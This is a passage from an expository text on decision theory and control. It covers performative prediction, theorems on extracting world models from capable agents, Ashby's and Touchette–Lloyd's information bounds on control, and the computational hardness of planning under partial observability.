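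Other agents sometimes adapt in ways that help. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but cannot talk beforehand. Neither can guarantee more than a 50% chance of meeting, since the other might pick either café. If one always goes to the same café and the other learns this, they meet every time. An agent that accepts only goals it can guarantee would turn down any goal that depends on cooperation.

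A Markov decision process can treat other people as part of the environment if their behaviour depends only on the current state. If they learn from what the agent does, the state has to include what they have learned. Otherwise, an achievable range computed from their past behaviour may be out of date as soon as the agent acts on it.

### When acting on a model changes what it describes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic policy. Suppose unemployment in a country, in per cent, is

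5 − 1/2 × (inflation − expected inflation),

because firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed on wages. People expect 2% inflation, and in years when it happens to reach 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A central bank that wants unemployment to stay at 4% might therefore aim for 4% inflation every year. Once people expect this, the difference in the brackets is zero and unemployment goes back to 5%.

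This failure can happen without a confounder. If the central bank raised inflation to 4% by surprise in a few randomly chosen years, it would correctly find that unemployment falls to 4%. But it would have measured the effect of a surprise, while a permanent policy also changes what people expect. The *Lucas critique* is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and how they form expectations, then derive how they would behave under a new policy. This works only as far as people's wants and their way of forming expectations stay the same. If people are slow to adapt, the old relationship may remain useful for a while.

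A forecast can change what it describes even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an app predicts how many people will visit a market. Some people avoid crowds, so when the app predicts f visitors, 120 − f/2 come. Before the app existed, 120 people came, so it first predicts 120, and only 60 come. It then predicts 60, and 90 come. If it always predicts the latest turnout, its next predictions are 90, 75, 82.5 and so on, and they settle at 80, the only prediction that matches the turnout it produces.

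If people react more strongly, so that 200 − 3f/2 visitors come when the app predicts f, a prediction of 80 still comes true. But if the app starts at 90 and then always predicts the last visitor count, it gets 65 visitors, then 102.5, then about 46, and its errors keep growing. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem *performative prediction* in 2020. They proved that, under certain conditions on how the forecaster measures error, repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the forecast.

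A forecast can also be useful without being accurate. If the market wants 100 visitors, the app can attract them under the original formula by falsely predicting 40. If the app kept doing this, people would presumably stop trusting it, and the formula would no longer describe how they respond.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Some researchers have doubted that capable agents need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise from reacting directly to the world, without an internal representation of it. Others often cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, as proof that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions,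 the best controller follows a deterministic policy, which could be to take the same action in every state.

Richens and colleagues prove a more informative result for an environment that is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses actions at random.

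Someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching a state immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such subgoals, or a choice between sequences, any one of which will do. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least

(1 − δ) × the best probability that any policy could achieve.

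The number δ measures the agent's *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best policy. At δ = 0 the agent achieves each of its goals as reliably as possible, while δ = 1 allows it to fail every time.

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the shopping robot's bus gets through, but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does. The robot starts at home and can always get back there. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

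- turn on the hall light, then take the bus ten times and get through at most k times;
- turn on the kitchen light, then take the bus ten times and get through more than k times.

The lights don't affect the bus, but the robot's choice of light shows which bet it prefers. If the bus gets through with probability 2/3 each time, the chances of winning are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
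|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A robot with no regret switches from the kitchen light to the hall light at k = 7. The observer subtracts 1/2 and divides by 10, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 bus rides instead of 10, the robot switches at k = 67, and the estimate is 0.665. The observer can recover all the transition probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and possible next state.

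Regret blurs the switching point. If δ is 0.6, the robot only has to reach 40% of the best chance, so it may make either bet at k = 6 and k = 7. It can then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate may be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability, an observer can always estimate it with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Ten rides require a depth of 21, one subgoal for the light and two for each ride. For the bus, the formula gives these limits:

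| Regret δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.047 |

An agent with a regret of 0.9 on very deep goals can therefore contain as much information as the formula guarantees for a perfect agent on goals a tenth as deep. When the regret δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

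Rare events are an exception that can matter in practice. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 0.003, even for an agent with no regret. That is three times the probability, so the agent could treat the accident as impossible. It might then accept a goal that sets a strict cap on accidents, with no way to tell whether it can stay under the cap.

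The theorem is less surprising given the goals it uses. An agent that can bet well on whether the bus will get through more than six times in ten clearly has information about how often the bus gets through. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs good performance on only a small set of these goals, and that other sets may also work. But ordinary competence, such as always getting home with apples, doesn't show that an agent can make such bets well.

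### Short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues also consider agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. They prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whether the desired state follows with probability 0.01 or 0.99, so the observer cannot tell which probability is correct.

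An agent can choose well for one step knowing only which action is most likely to work, but it needs to know how likely that action is to work before it can decide whether to accept a goal. A robot that knows walking is more reliable than taking the bus can choose correctly between them, but it cannot promise to get apples with 90% reliability unless it also knows how often walking succeeds.

### Tests and extensions of the theorem

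Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method, which used only the agents' choices, in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The method's average error at depth 50 fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the method still worked because their average regret was low.

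However, each agent in the experiment already contained an explicit world model, which it used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one as they become more capable.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. It allows the agent to choose at random, provided that the agent's regret is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, so at a regret of 1/2 its choices may carry no information. Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that don't randomise. The observer offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, rather than counting successes in any order, and the error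 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Cifuentes's version also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if all states look the same. This seems paradoxical, but it is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually get to the bus stop and take the bus often enough, so it only needs knowledge for its initial bet. It may even attain the goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. Both restrictions matter in practice because most errands have a deadline and most people want to know whether they have succeeded.

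### Adapting to interventions

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem concerns agents that pursue one objective while the environment changes around them. Suppose a wholesaler sees whether a shop is advertising and decides whether to keep a spare van ready. The van pays off if the shop has more than a 70% chance of selling out. Normally, shops that advertise sell out 78% of the time, so the wholesaler should keep a van ready for them. If the council orders every shop to advertise, the chance drops to 60% and the van no longer pays off. A wholesaler that had learned only the correlation between advertising and selling out would still keep the van ready.

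Richens and Everitt suppose that an agent knows which intervention has taken place and chooses well after each of a large set of interventions. These include fixing any variable at some value, changing its value by a fixed rule, and choosing among such changes at random. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer can then work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the objective, including variables the agent never sees.

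The observer again looks for the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose every shop has to advertise and, in a random fraction q of weeks, someone buys any leftover stock. The chance of selling out is then q + 0.6 × (1 − q), which reaches 70% at q = 1/4. An observer who knows when the van pays off and sees the wholesaler change its decision at q = 1/4 can solve for the 0.6.

If the agent has some regret, the observer gets an approximate model. For small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, a nearly correct causal model is enough to find a policy with little regret after any of these interventions.

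Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. An agent that can predict next week's combination of advertising and sell-outs for each available action can plan for any goal involving them, as long as nothing else changes. But if both happen in the same week, its predictions may be the same whether advertising affects sell-outs, sell-outs affect advertising or demand affects both. The agent doesn't need to know which explanation is correct until someone intervenes on advertising or sell-outs.

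The 2024 theorem is also narrower because it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. This excludes the shopping robot, whose actions determine where it is next, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every environmental variable, which no one could check for a real agent.

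Neither theorem establishes that the agent uses its model. A huge table listing the right action for every situation would satisfy both theorems, since an observer could recover the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show whether the agent plans with its model or what it knows in any deeper sense. An agent might therefore act on accurate probabilities without being able to report them or state its own chance of success.

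Poor performance doesn't prove ignorance either, because an agent with a good model may plan badly. Neither theorem provides a way to acquire the model. An agent that has only the sales totals can't learn what advertising does, however much it trains on them. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, and the 2024 theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Neither covers opponents like Ben, who change their behaviour without warning because they have learned the agent's policy.

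### Training language models to predict responses

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models directly to predict their environments. The team collected more than 10 million interaction records from seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines and Android phones. It then trained models to predict what the environment would return after each action.

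To test whether this helps an agent act, the team trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning only to predict the environment's next response. They then tested it, without further training, on tasks requiring many steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works by typing commands, the model's prediction accuracy rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it, and the share of tasks it completed rose from about 33% to 40%.

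One task was to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting messages to the list. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking whether the address existed, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the address first. It added the list's addresses to the server's table of known recipients and passed all the tests.

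The two percentages cover only the steps at which the model wrote down a prediction. Training may have changed when the model wrote one, so the figures may compare different sets of steps. The developer also took these measurements itself. Even at 78.3%, errors can build up over a long plan.

The training caused both the better prediction and the better performance, just as demand causes both advertising and sell-outs. The team regards the figures as direct evidence that the first improvement led to the second, but the training may also have helped in other ways, for example by improving the model's reasoning or its handling of long texts. A stronger test would replace correct predictions with false ones and measure how many more tasks the agent fails.

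On the team's own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, models predict some environments much better than others. Another language model compares each predicted response with the real one and scores it for accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. Of the 16 models listed, the team's largest had the highest average, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score was 68.5 for software engineering but only 37.8 for web search, where the content keeps changing.

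Records of interaction can be confounded in the same way as the sales figures. Some of the team's data came from public recordings of people using terminals. Someone who types a file's name usually knows that the file exists, so commands to open a file would nearly always work in these recordings. An agent that guesses the name would fail more often. A model trained only on these recordings could overestimate how often the agent's commands will work. The team's main source of data was agents working on machines that the team had set up. This should reduce the problem, because those agents sometimes guess wrong.

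## How much information steering requires

An agent with a perfect model of its environment can still fail if it doesn't know what state the environment is in. The agent with the coin under the cup knows what turning the coin does, but it gets heads only half the time until it looks. Several theorems show how many bits an agent has to observe to steer an outcome by a given amount.

### Requisite variety

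The psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out an early result of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on regulation in machines and living things. Suppose the wind leaves a shop's revolving sign pointing north, east, south or west overnight. In the morning, an agent can leave the sign alone or give it a half turn.

| The wind leaves the sign pointing | Result of leaving it | Result of a half turn |
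|---|---|---|
| North | North | South |
| East | East | West |
| South | South | North |
| West | West | East |

If the agent gives the sign a half turn whenever it points south or west, the sign always ends up pointing north or east. With only two responses, no rule can narrow this to one direction. Each response sends different starting directions to different final ones, so two responses can bring at most two of the four starting directions to north. If the agent can also give quarter turns to the left or right, it has four responses and can make the sign point north every day.

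Ashby's *law of requisite variety* generalises this. The *variety* of a set is the number of different possibilities in it, or the logarithm of that number. When measured as a logarithm, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the agent's responses. The sign's disturbances have 2 bits of variety and the first agent's responses have 1 bit, so the outcomes have at least 1 bit.

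An agent may lack variety because it cannot sense enough or because it cannot act in enough ways. Ashby's examples include a driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen and a ship whose rudder is stuck. Empowerment measures the channel from actions to outcomes, so it concerns limits on action, like the stuck rudder. Ashby also describes a water bath with a thermostat that has no advance signal when someone is about to put a cold flask in the water, and reacts only once the water starts to cool. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because if the temperature stayed exactly constant, the thermostat would have nothing to react to.

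In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is a limited tautology, and that designers who take it for a general truth may overlook good options. For example, they might overlook a spring that pulls the sign back to north, which reduces four directions to one without any response from the agent. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a summary of Ashby's principle, accounts for this effect by subtracting a further term for buffering, the variety removed without active regulation.

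### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a version of the law that takes account of probabilities, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). Let S be the initial state of the environment, A the agent's action and S′ the state afterwards, and let H now stand for entropy. Call an agent *blind* if its action is independent of the initial state. A blind agent may do the same thing every time or toss a coin. The theorem is

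H(S) − H(S′) ≤ B + I(S; A),

where I(S; A) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, and B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind agent can achieve from any starting distribution.

If the sign is equally likely to point in each of the four directions, its entropy is 2 bits. Turning it without looking leaves the entropy unchanged, so B is zero. An agent that learns only whether the sign points north or east, rather than south or west, has 1 bit of information and can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. Fitting the spring would raise B to 2 bits, so the agent would not need to look.

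The proof compares an agent that observes with a collection of blind ones:

1. Consider only the occasions on which the agent takes some particular action a. On these occasions, it behaves exactly like a blind agent that always takes a. The initial state has a different distribution, since the agent chose a for a reason, but B covers every starting distribution. So H(S | a) − H(S′ | a) ≤ B, where both entropies are for these occasions only.
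2. Average over the actions. This gives H(S | A) − H(S′ | A) ≤ B.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the agent took is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′ | A). It follows that H(S | A) − H(S′) ≤ B.
4. Add H(S) − H(S | A) to both sides. This difference is the mutual information I(S; A), so the result is the theorem.

The theorem would be false if B covered only the starting distribution the agent faces. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, shows this with a game in which the agent has to guess a five-digit binary code. A correct guess resets the code to 00000, and a wrong one changes it at random to any of the other 31 codes. Suppose the code is equally likely to be one of two. An agent that sees the code has 1 bit of information and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. A blind agent guesses wrong at least half the time, which raises the entropy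 to at least 3.5 bits, a reduction of −2.5 bits at best. With that figure for B, the theorem would limit the first agent's reduction to −1.5 bits. The true B is zero, because a blind agent that faces only one possible code can always guess it.

The bound can be far below the information an agent actually uses. In an easier version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the code unchanged, and B is 1 bit. An agent that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem proves only that its guesses carry at least 1.17 bits about the code, although they carry 4. If every code in the game ends in 1, the same agent reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, and the bound rises to 3 bits. An observer can therefore learn more by testing the agent from several starting distributions.

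A faulty sensor can also provide more information than the agent converts into a reduction in entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* considers an agent that turns a coin over whenever its sensor reports tails. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten and the coin starts out fair, the sensor provides 0.53 bits and the coin's entropy falls by the same amount. If the coin already shows heads 80% of the time, the sensor provides 0.36 bits but the entropy falls by only 0.25 bits.

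### Holding a system in place

In some systems, uncertainty about the state grows with every step, and an agent has to keep observing just to stop that growth. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to a chaotic system in which every available action stretches the range of possible states. If the range at least doubles each time, a blind agent's uncertainty grows by at least 1 bit per step, and an observing agent needs at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the range from growing. On the idealised pinball table, a small error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. A player who could nudge the ball after each bounce would therefore need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information per bounce to keep the error from growing.

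*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt et al., 2026) extends this to systems with random noise. Suppose a controller keeps a system in a steady distribution and then stops. While the controller was running, information must have flowed from the system to the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy starts to rise when control stops.

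One of their examples amounts to a coin that turns itself over at random, once an hour on average. To keep it showing heads a fraction p of the time, a controller needs at least

(2p − 1) × log₂ [p / (1 − p)] bits per hour.

| Share of time showing heads | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed per hour | 0 | 0.49 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Perfect reliability would require an infinite information rate. To achieve 70% reliability with as little information as possible, a controller should sometimes turn the coin from heads to tails. These deliberate mistakes make its actions depend less on which side is up, which saves more information than the extra corrections use.

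### Comparing an agent with its blind twin

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem compares an agent with the best blind agent at reducing entropy. Another bound compares it with a blind copy of itself, and to state it we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a distribution P from another distribution Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits from a fair coin. This is how much evidence an average toss of that coin gives against the theory that it is fair.

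Divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. A two-headed coin has a divergence of 1 bit from a fair coin, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because a single tails rules out a two-headed coin.

Now suppose that an agent makes an observation O and takes an action A, and that together they lead to an outcome Y. Its blind twin takes each action equally often, but chooses without regard to O. In the notation of the do-operator, which marks actions set by intervention, the twin's outcomes have the distribution P(Y | do(A)). The *do-divergence bound* is

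D(P(Y) ‖ P(Y | do(A))) ≤ I(A; O).

To prove it, start by comparing the two agents on everything that happens, including their observations and actions. This can only increase the divergence, because someone who sees only the outcomes has less evidence for telling the agents apart. The full comparison is the average, over what the real agent sees and does, of

log₂ [P(O) P(A | O) P(Y | A, O) / (P(O) P(A) P(Y | A, O))].

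The factors for the observation and the outcome cancel because both agents act in the same world. This leaves the average of log₂ [P(A | O) / P(A)], which is the mutual information between action and observation.

James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas. It opens the door when a molecule approaches from the left and shuts it when one approaches from the right, until all n molecules are on the right. If the demon couldn't see the molecules, each would be equally likely to end up on either side, so the probability that all of them ended up on the right would be 1/2ⁿ. The divergence is log₂ 2ⁿ = n bits, so the way the demon moves the door must carry at least n bits about the molecules. For a litre of air, that is about 2.5 × 10²² bits. A demon that gets each molecule to the right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, still needs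 at least 0.53 bits per molecule. The argument uses only probability, not the second law of thermodynamics, which the demon seemed to violate.

### From low entropy to a goal

Touchette and Lloyd say that the ability to limit a system's entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. Low entropy means only that the outcome is predictable, and a predictable outcome can be bad.

Suppose it rains on half of all days and someone has an errand to run. She can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and she succeeds only if she takes an umbrella on a rainy day or goes without one on a dry day. The weather has an entropy of 1 bit. If she always stays at home, she always fails, so the outcome has no entropy and B is 1 bit. If she checks the weather and succeeds 99% of the time, the entropy falls by only 0.92 bits. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem then implies only that her choices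 carry at least −0.08 bits of information about the weather, which is uninformative because the amount can't be negative anyway.

The do-divergence bound is tighter. If she took the umbrella on half of all days without any information about the weather, she would succeed 50% of the time. The divergence between her 99% success rate and this 50% is 0.92 bits, so her choices must carry at least that much information about the weather.

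Other goals require high entropy. In matching pennies, Anna does best by playing heads and tails equally often, which maximises the entropy of her play and needs no information about Ben. Leighton and colleagues also describe a case where the target distribution is wider than the one the system would settle into by itself, and the best controller needs no information.

A theorem from 2026 replaces low entropy with an explicit *goal distribution* G, which specifies how likely each outcome should be in each initial state. An agent's *loss* is the divergence of G from the distribution of outcomes that the agent actually produces, averaged over the initial states. Let L be the smallest loss that any blind agent can achieve. If an agent meets the goal exactly, then

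I(A; S) ≥ L.

This case follows from applying the argument for the do-divergence bound to each initial state separately. On average over the states, the agent's outcomes diverge from its blind twin's by at most I(A; S). If the agent's outcomes match G exactly, this average divergence is the twin's loss, which is at least L. For an agent that falls short of the goal, the theorem subtracts the agent's own loss and a correction that disappears as the agent approaches the goal. When the comparison is with an agent that has some information, the theorem bounds how much more the better agent must have.

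In the umbrella example, success has probability 1 under G in any weather. The best a blind agent can do is toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. She therefore needs one full bit of information about the weather to succeed every time.

### A service with six faults

An agent does not always need to identify the initial state completely. Suppose an online service can fail in six ways, and the agent has time for only one of five possible repairs.

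| Fault | Probability | Repairs that work | Best blind agent's chance of fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory full | 1/4 | Restart, add memory | 1/2 |
| Frozen process | 1/4 | Restart | 1/2 |
| Bad update | 1/8 | Restore old version | 1/4 |
| Wrong setting | 1/8 | Restore old version | 1/4 |
| Full disk | 1/8 | Delete logs | 1/8 |
| Expired certificate | 1/8 | Renew certificate | 1/8 |

The goal is for the service to work again after every fault. A blind agent's loss is the average of log₂(1/c) over the faults, where c is its chance of fixing a given fault. The agent in the table restarts the service half the time, restores the old version a quarter of the time, deletes logs and renews the certificate an eighth of the time each, and never adds memory. Its loss is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

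A procedure much like the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this agent. It starts by giving each repair a probability of 1/5. In each round, it divides each fault's probability by the agent's current chance of fixing that fault, then multiplies each repair's probability by the sum of these ratios for the faults that repair fixes. After one round, restarting has a probability of 3/8 and adding memory 1/8. Each later round halves the probability of adding memory, adds the amount removed to restarting, and leaves the other three unchanged. The loss falls from 2.07 bits to 1.85, then 1.80, and approaches 1.75.

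An agent that always chooses a working repair therefore needs at least 1.75 bits of information about the fault. This is less than the faults' entropy of 2.5 bits because the agent doesn't have to distinguish full memory from a frozen process, or a bad update from a wrong setting. It uses exactly 1.75 bits if it restarts the service for either of the first two faults and restores the old version for either of the last two.

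The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a much weaker bound here. A blind agent could renew the certificate whatever the fault is. If the fault is equally likely to be any of the other five, the service is certain to stay down, so this useless policy reduces the entropy by log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The perfect agent reduces it by 2.5 bits, so the theorem implies only that it needs at least the difference, 0.18 bits, of information.

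The figure of 1.75 bits applies to a demanding goal, where the loss is infinite if the agent has no chance of fixing one of the faults. The best blind agent in the table therefore spreads its efforts across the faults and fixes only 34% of failures. An agent that always restarts the service fixes 50% without observing anything, so a goal of fixing half the failures requires no information.

### Information without understanding

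All these bounds give the minimum information an agent needs to succeed, but an agent with that much information may still fail. As with the swapped wires, choices that are always wrong can carry as much information as choices that are always right. In the code game, an agent that sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of information but never guesses correctly. Even perfect information doesn't help when no action affects the outcome.

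The information also does not have to come from a model of how the environment works. The float in a cistern rises with the water and closes the valve when the tank is full. The valve's position carries a good deal of information about the water level, but nothing in the float represents pipes, pumps or what would happen if someone replaced the valve. *Proof Explained* makes the same distinction. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns what a policy's actions reveal about the initial state, and the paper leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models the dynamics.

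*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures information about the dynamics directly. It considers environments with n states and m actions, where every set of transition probabilities is initially equally likely. The goal is to maximise a fixed reward, which can be any non-constant function of the state. There are mⁿ deterministic memoryless policies, and each is best in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into an environment that favours another. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the environments, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the dynamics.

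With three states and two actions, this comes to 3 bits about an environment that takes 12 independent probabilities to describe. Those bits identify the better action in each state but not how often it works. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem reveal much more about their environment because they have to do well at many different goals.

Mutual information is also an average over many possible situations, so an observer cannot infer it from one success. A person who takes an umbrella every day has one whenever it rains, but her choice carries no information about the weather. Likewise, a fixed policy may happen to be the best one for its environment. An observer can distinguish such luck from information only by checking whether the agent's behaviour changes when the environment does.

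## When a possible plan is not an available option

A vault has a lock with 1,000 possible combinations, and only one of them opens it. An agent can enter any combination, but if it has no idea which one is right, its first try works with probability 1/1,000. So the agent can open the vault in the sense that one of the actions it can take would work, but not in the sense that it can reliably choose that action.

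The two senses correspond to two calculations. Let s be the right combination, G the goal of opening the vault with one try, and π a policy. If the agent can pick its policy after learning s, its best chance is

Σ P(s) × max P(G | π, s) = 1,

where the sum runs over the combinations and the maximum over policies. If it has to pick its policy without knowing s, its best chance is

max Σ P(s) × P(G | π, s) = 1/1,000.

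The formulas differ only in where they take the maximum. Only the figure of 1/1,000 describes what the agent can achieve. To be sure of opening the lock on one try, the agent needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information about the combination. More tries also help. If the lock allows three before it seals permanently, the agent's chance is 3/1,000, and if it allows 1,000, the agent is sure to get in.

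### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

Logicians who study games make the same distinction without using probabilities. They call a strategy *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. "Enter the right combination, whatever it is" is not uniform, because it prescribes different digits in situations that look identical to the agent. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, allow non-uniform strategies and add a way to express in the logic that a particular strategy must be uniform.

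Uniformity alone isn't enough, because a uniform strategy can succeed by luck. "Enter 427" is uniform, and it opens the vault if the combination happens to be 427. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) distinguishes *objective winning*, where a strategy works from the actual starting position, from *subjective winning*, where the players also know that it works. A player knows this only if the strategy works from every starting position she considers possible. With one try, no strategy for the vault is subjectively winning, but with 1,000 tries, entering every combination is subjectively winning.

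A player may also know that she has a winning strategy without knowing which it is. In an example from *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), one player sets a hidden value to 0 or 1, and the second player then wins by choosing the opposite value. The second player knows that one of her two moves wins, but not which one. This is *de dicto* knowledge that a winning move exists. To be sure of winning, she needs *de re* knowledge, which means knowing of a particular move that it wins.

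Another agent may have the missing knowledge. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) describes a wartime convoy that the British want to save. After an intelligence report on the Germans, the British know that they have a strategy for saving it, but they don't know what the strategy is. The Russians presumably know where their own mines are, so the allies together may know enough to act. Similarly, two bank clerks who each know half of a combination can open a vault that neither can open alone, if they talk to each other.

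All of these definitions require certainty, but most goals don't. An agent that has to succeed nine times out of ten needs only a single policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 and that it can follow using the information it will have.

### The difficulty of finding a plan

To find such a policy, the agent has to solve a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which its observations may reveal only part of the state. Partial observability makes planning far harder.

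When the agent sees the state, its best action depends only on that state and the number of steps left, so it can work backward from the end with the Bellman equations. With ten states and ten steps, it has 100 small problems to solve. If it can't see the state, its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. Suppose there are two actions and two possible observations after each. A plan for five steps must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ deterministic policies, or about two billion. For ten steps, the number of policies has 308 digits.

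Clever methods avoid going through the whole list, but there is probably no method that is always fast. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that a computer can solve the fully observed version of the problem in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows like some fixed power of the problem's size. They also showed that the partially observed version with a finite horizon is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast method for POMDPs would therefore give a fast method for everything in PSPACE, including the *NP-complete* problems, whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody has found a method that is always fast.

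The difficulty of planning also depends on how the problem is described. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each takes one sentence to describe but has 10²⁰ combinations, so a method that is fast relative to the number of states can be far too slow relative to the length of the description. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* lists compact descriptions, hidden states and the type of policy allowed among the factors that determine how hard planning is.

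Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) cites a 1999 proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that this holds even for an agent that observes nothing and carries out a fixed list of actions. Suppose the question is whether any list reaches the goal with probability above 0.9. A computer can check all lists of one action, then all lists of two, and so on. This search will find a good enough list if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and no algorithm can recognize every case in which the search should be stopped.

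The survey adds that finding even a nearly optimal policy is undecidable when the agent discounts later rewards. That seems too strong. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at most one point per step, all rewards after step 917 are worth less than 0.01 points in total. An agent can ignore them and solve a finite-horizon problem, which is decidable, though possibly very slow to solve. An exact comparison, such as whether the best policy earns strictly more than 50 points, can remain undecidable.

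### What worst-case results imply

These theorems rule out a method that is fast, or even correct, for every problem, but a particular problem may still be easy. The vault is a POMDP with 1,000 hidden states, yet the obvious solution is to try a new combination each time. Restricting the agent can also make the question easier. If the agent has only a small memory, deciding whether it can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes is NP-complete, as the title of *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) states. That is still hard in the worst case, but a computer can always find the answer eventually.

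To rule out a goal, an agent needs an upper bound on its chance of success. It can compute one by solving the problem as if it could see the state, which is much easier. This gives an upper bound because extra information never lowers the best chance of success. If a courier could not make the delivery in time even with perfect knowledge of the traffic, she can't make it without that knowledge. For the vault, however, this bound is 1 while the actual best chance is 1/1,000, so the bound can't be used to rule out the goal.

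An agent may therefore have to report that it doesn't know whether it can achieve a goal, and sometimes no amount of computing will settle the question.

### Acts that an agent may fail to perform

Even an agent that has found a good plan may not carry it out. Standard decision theory tends to hide this possibility. It ranks an act A by its expected value,

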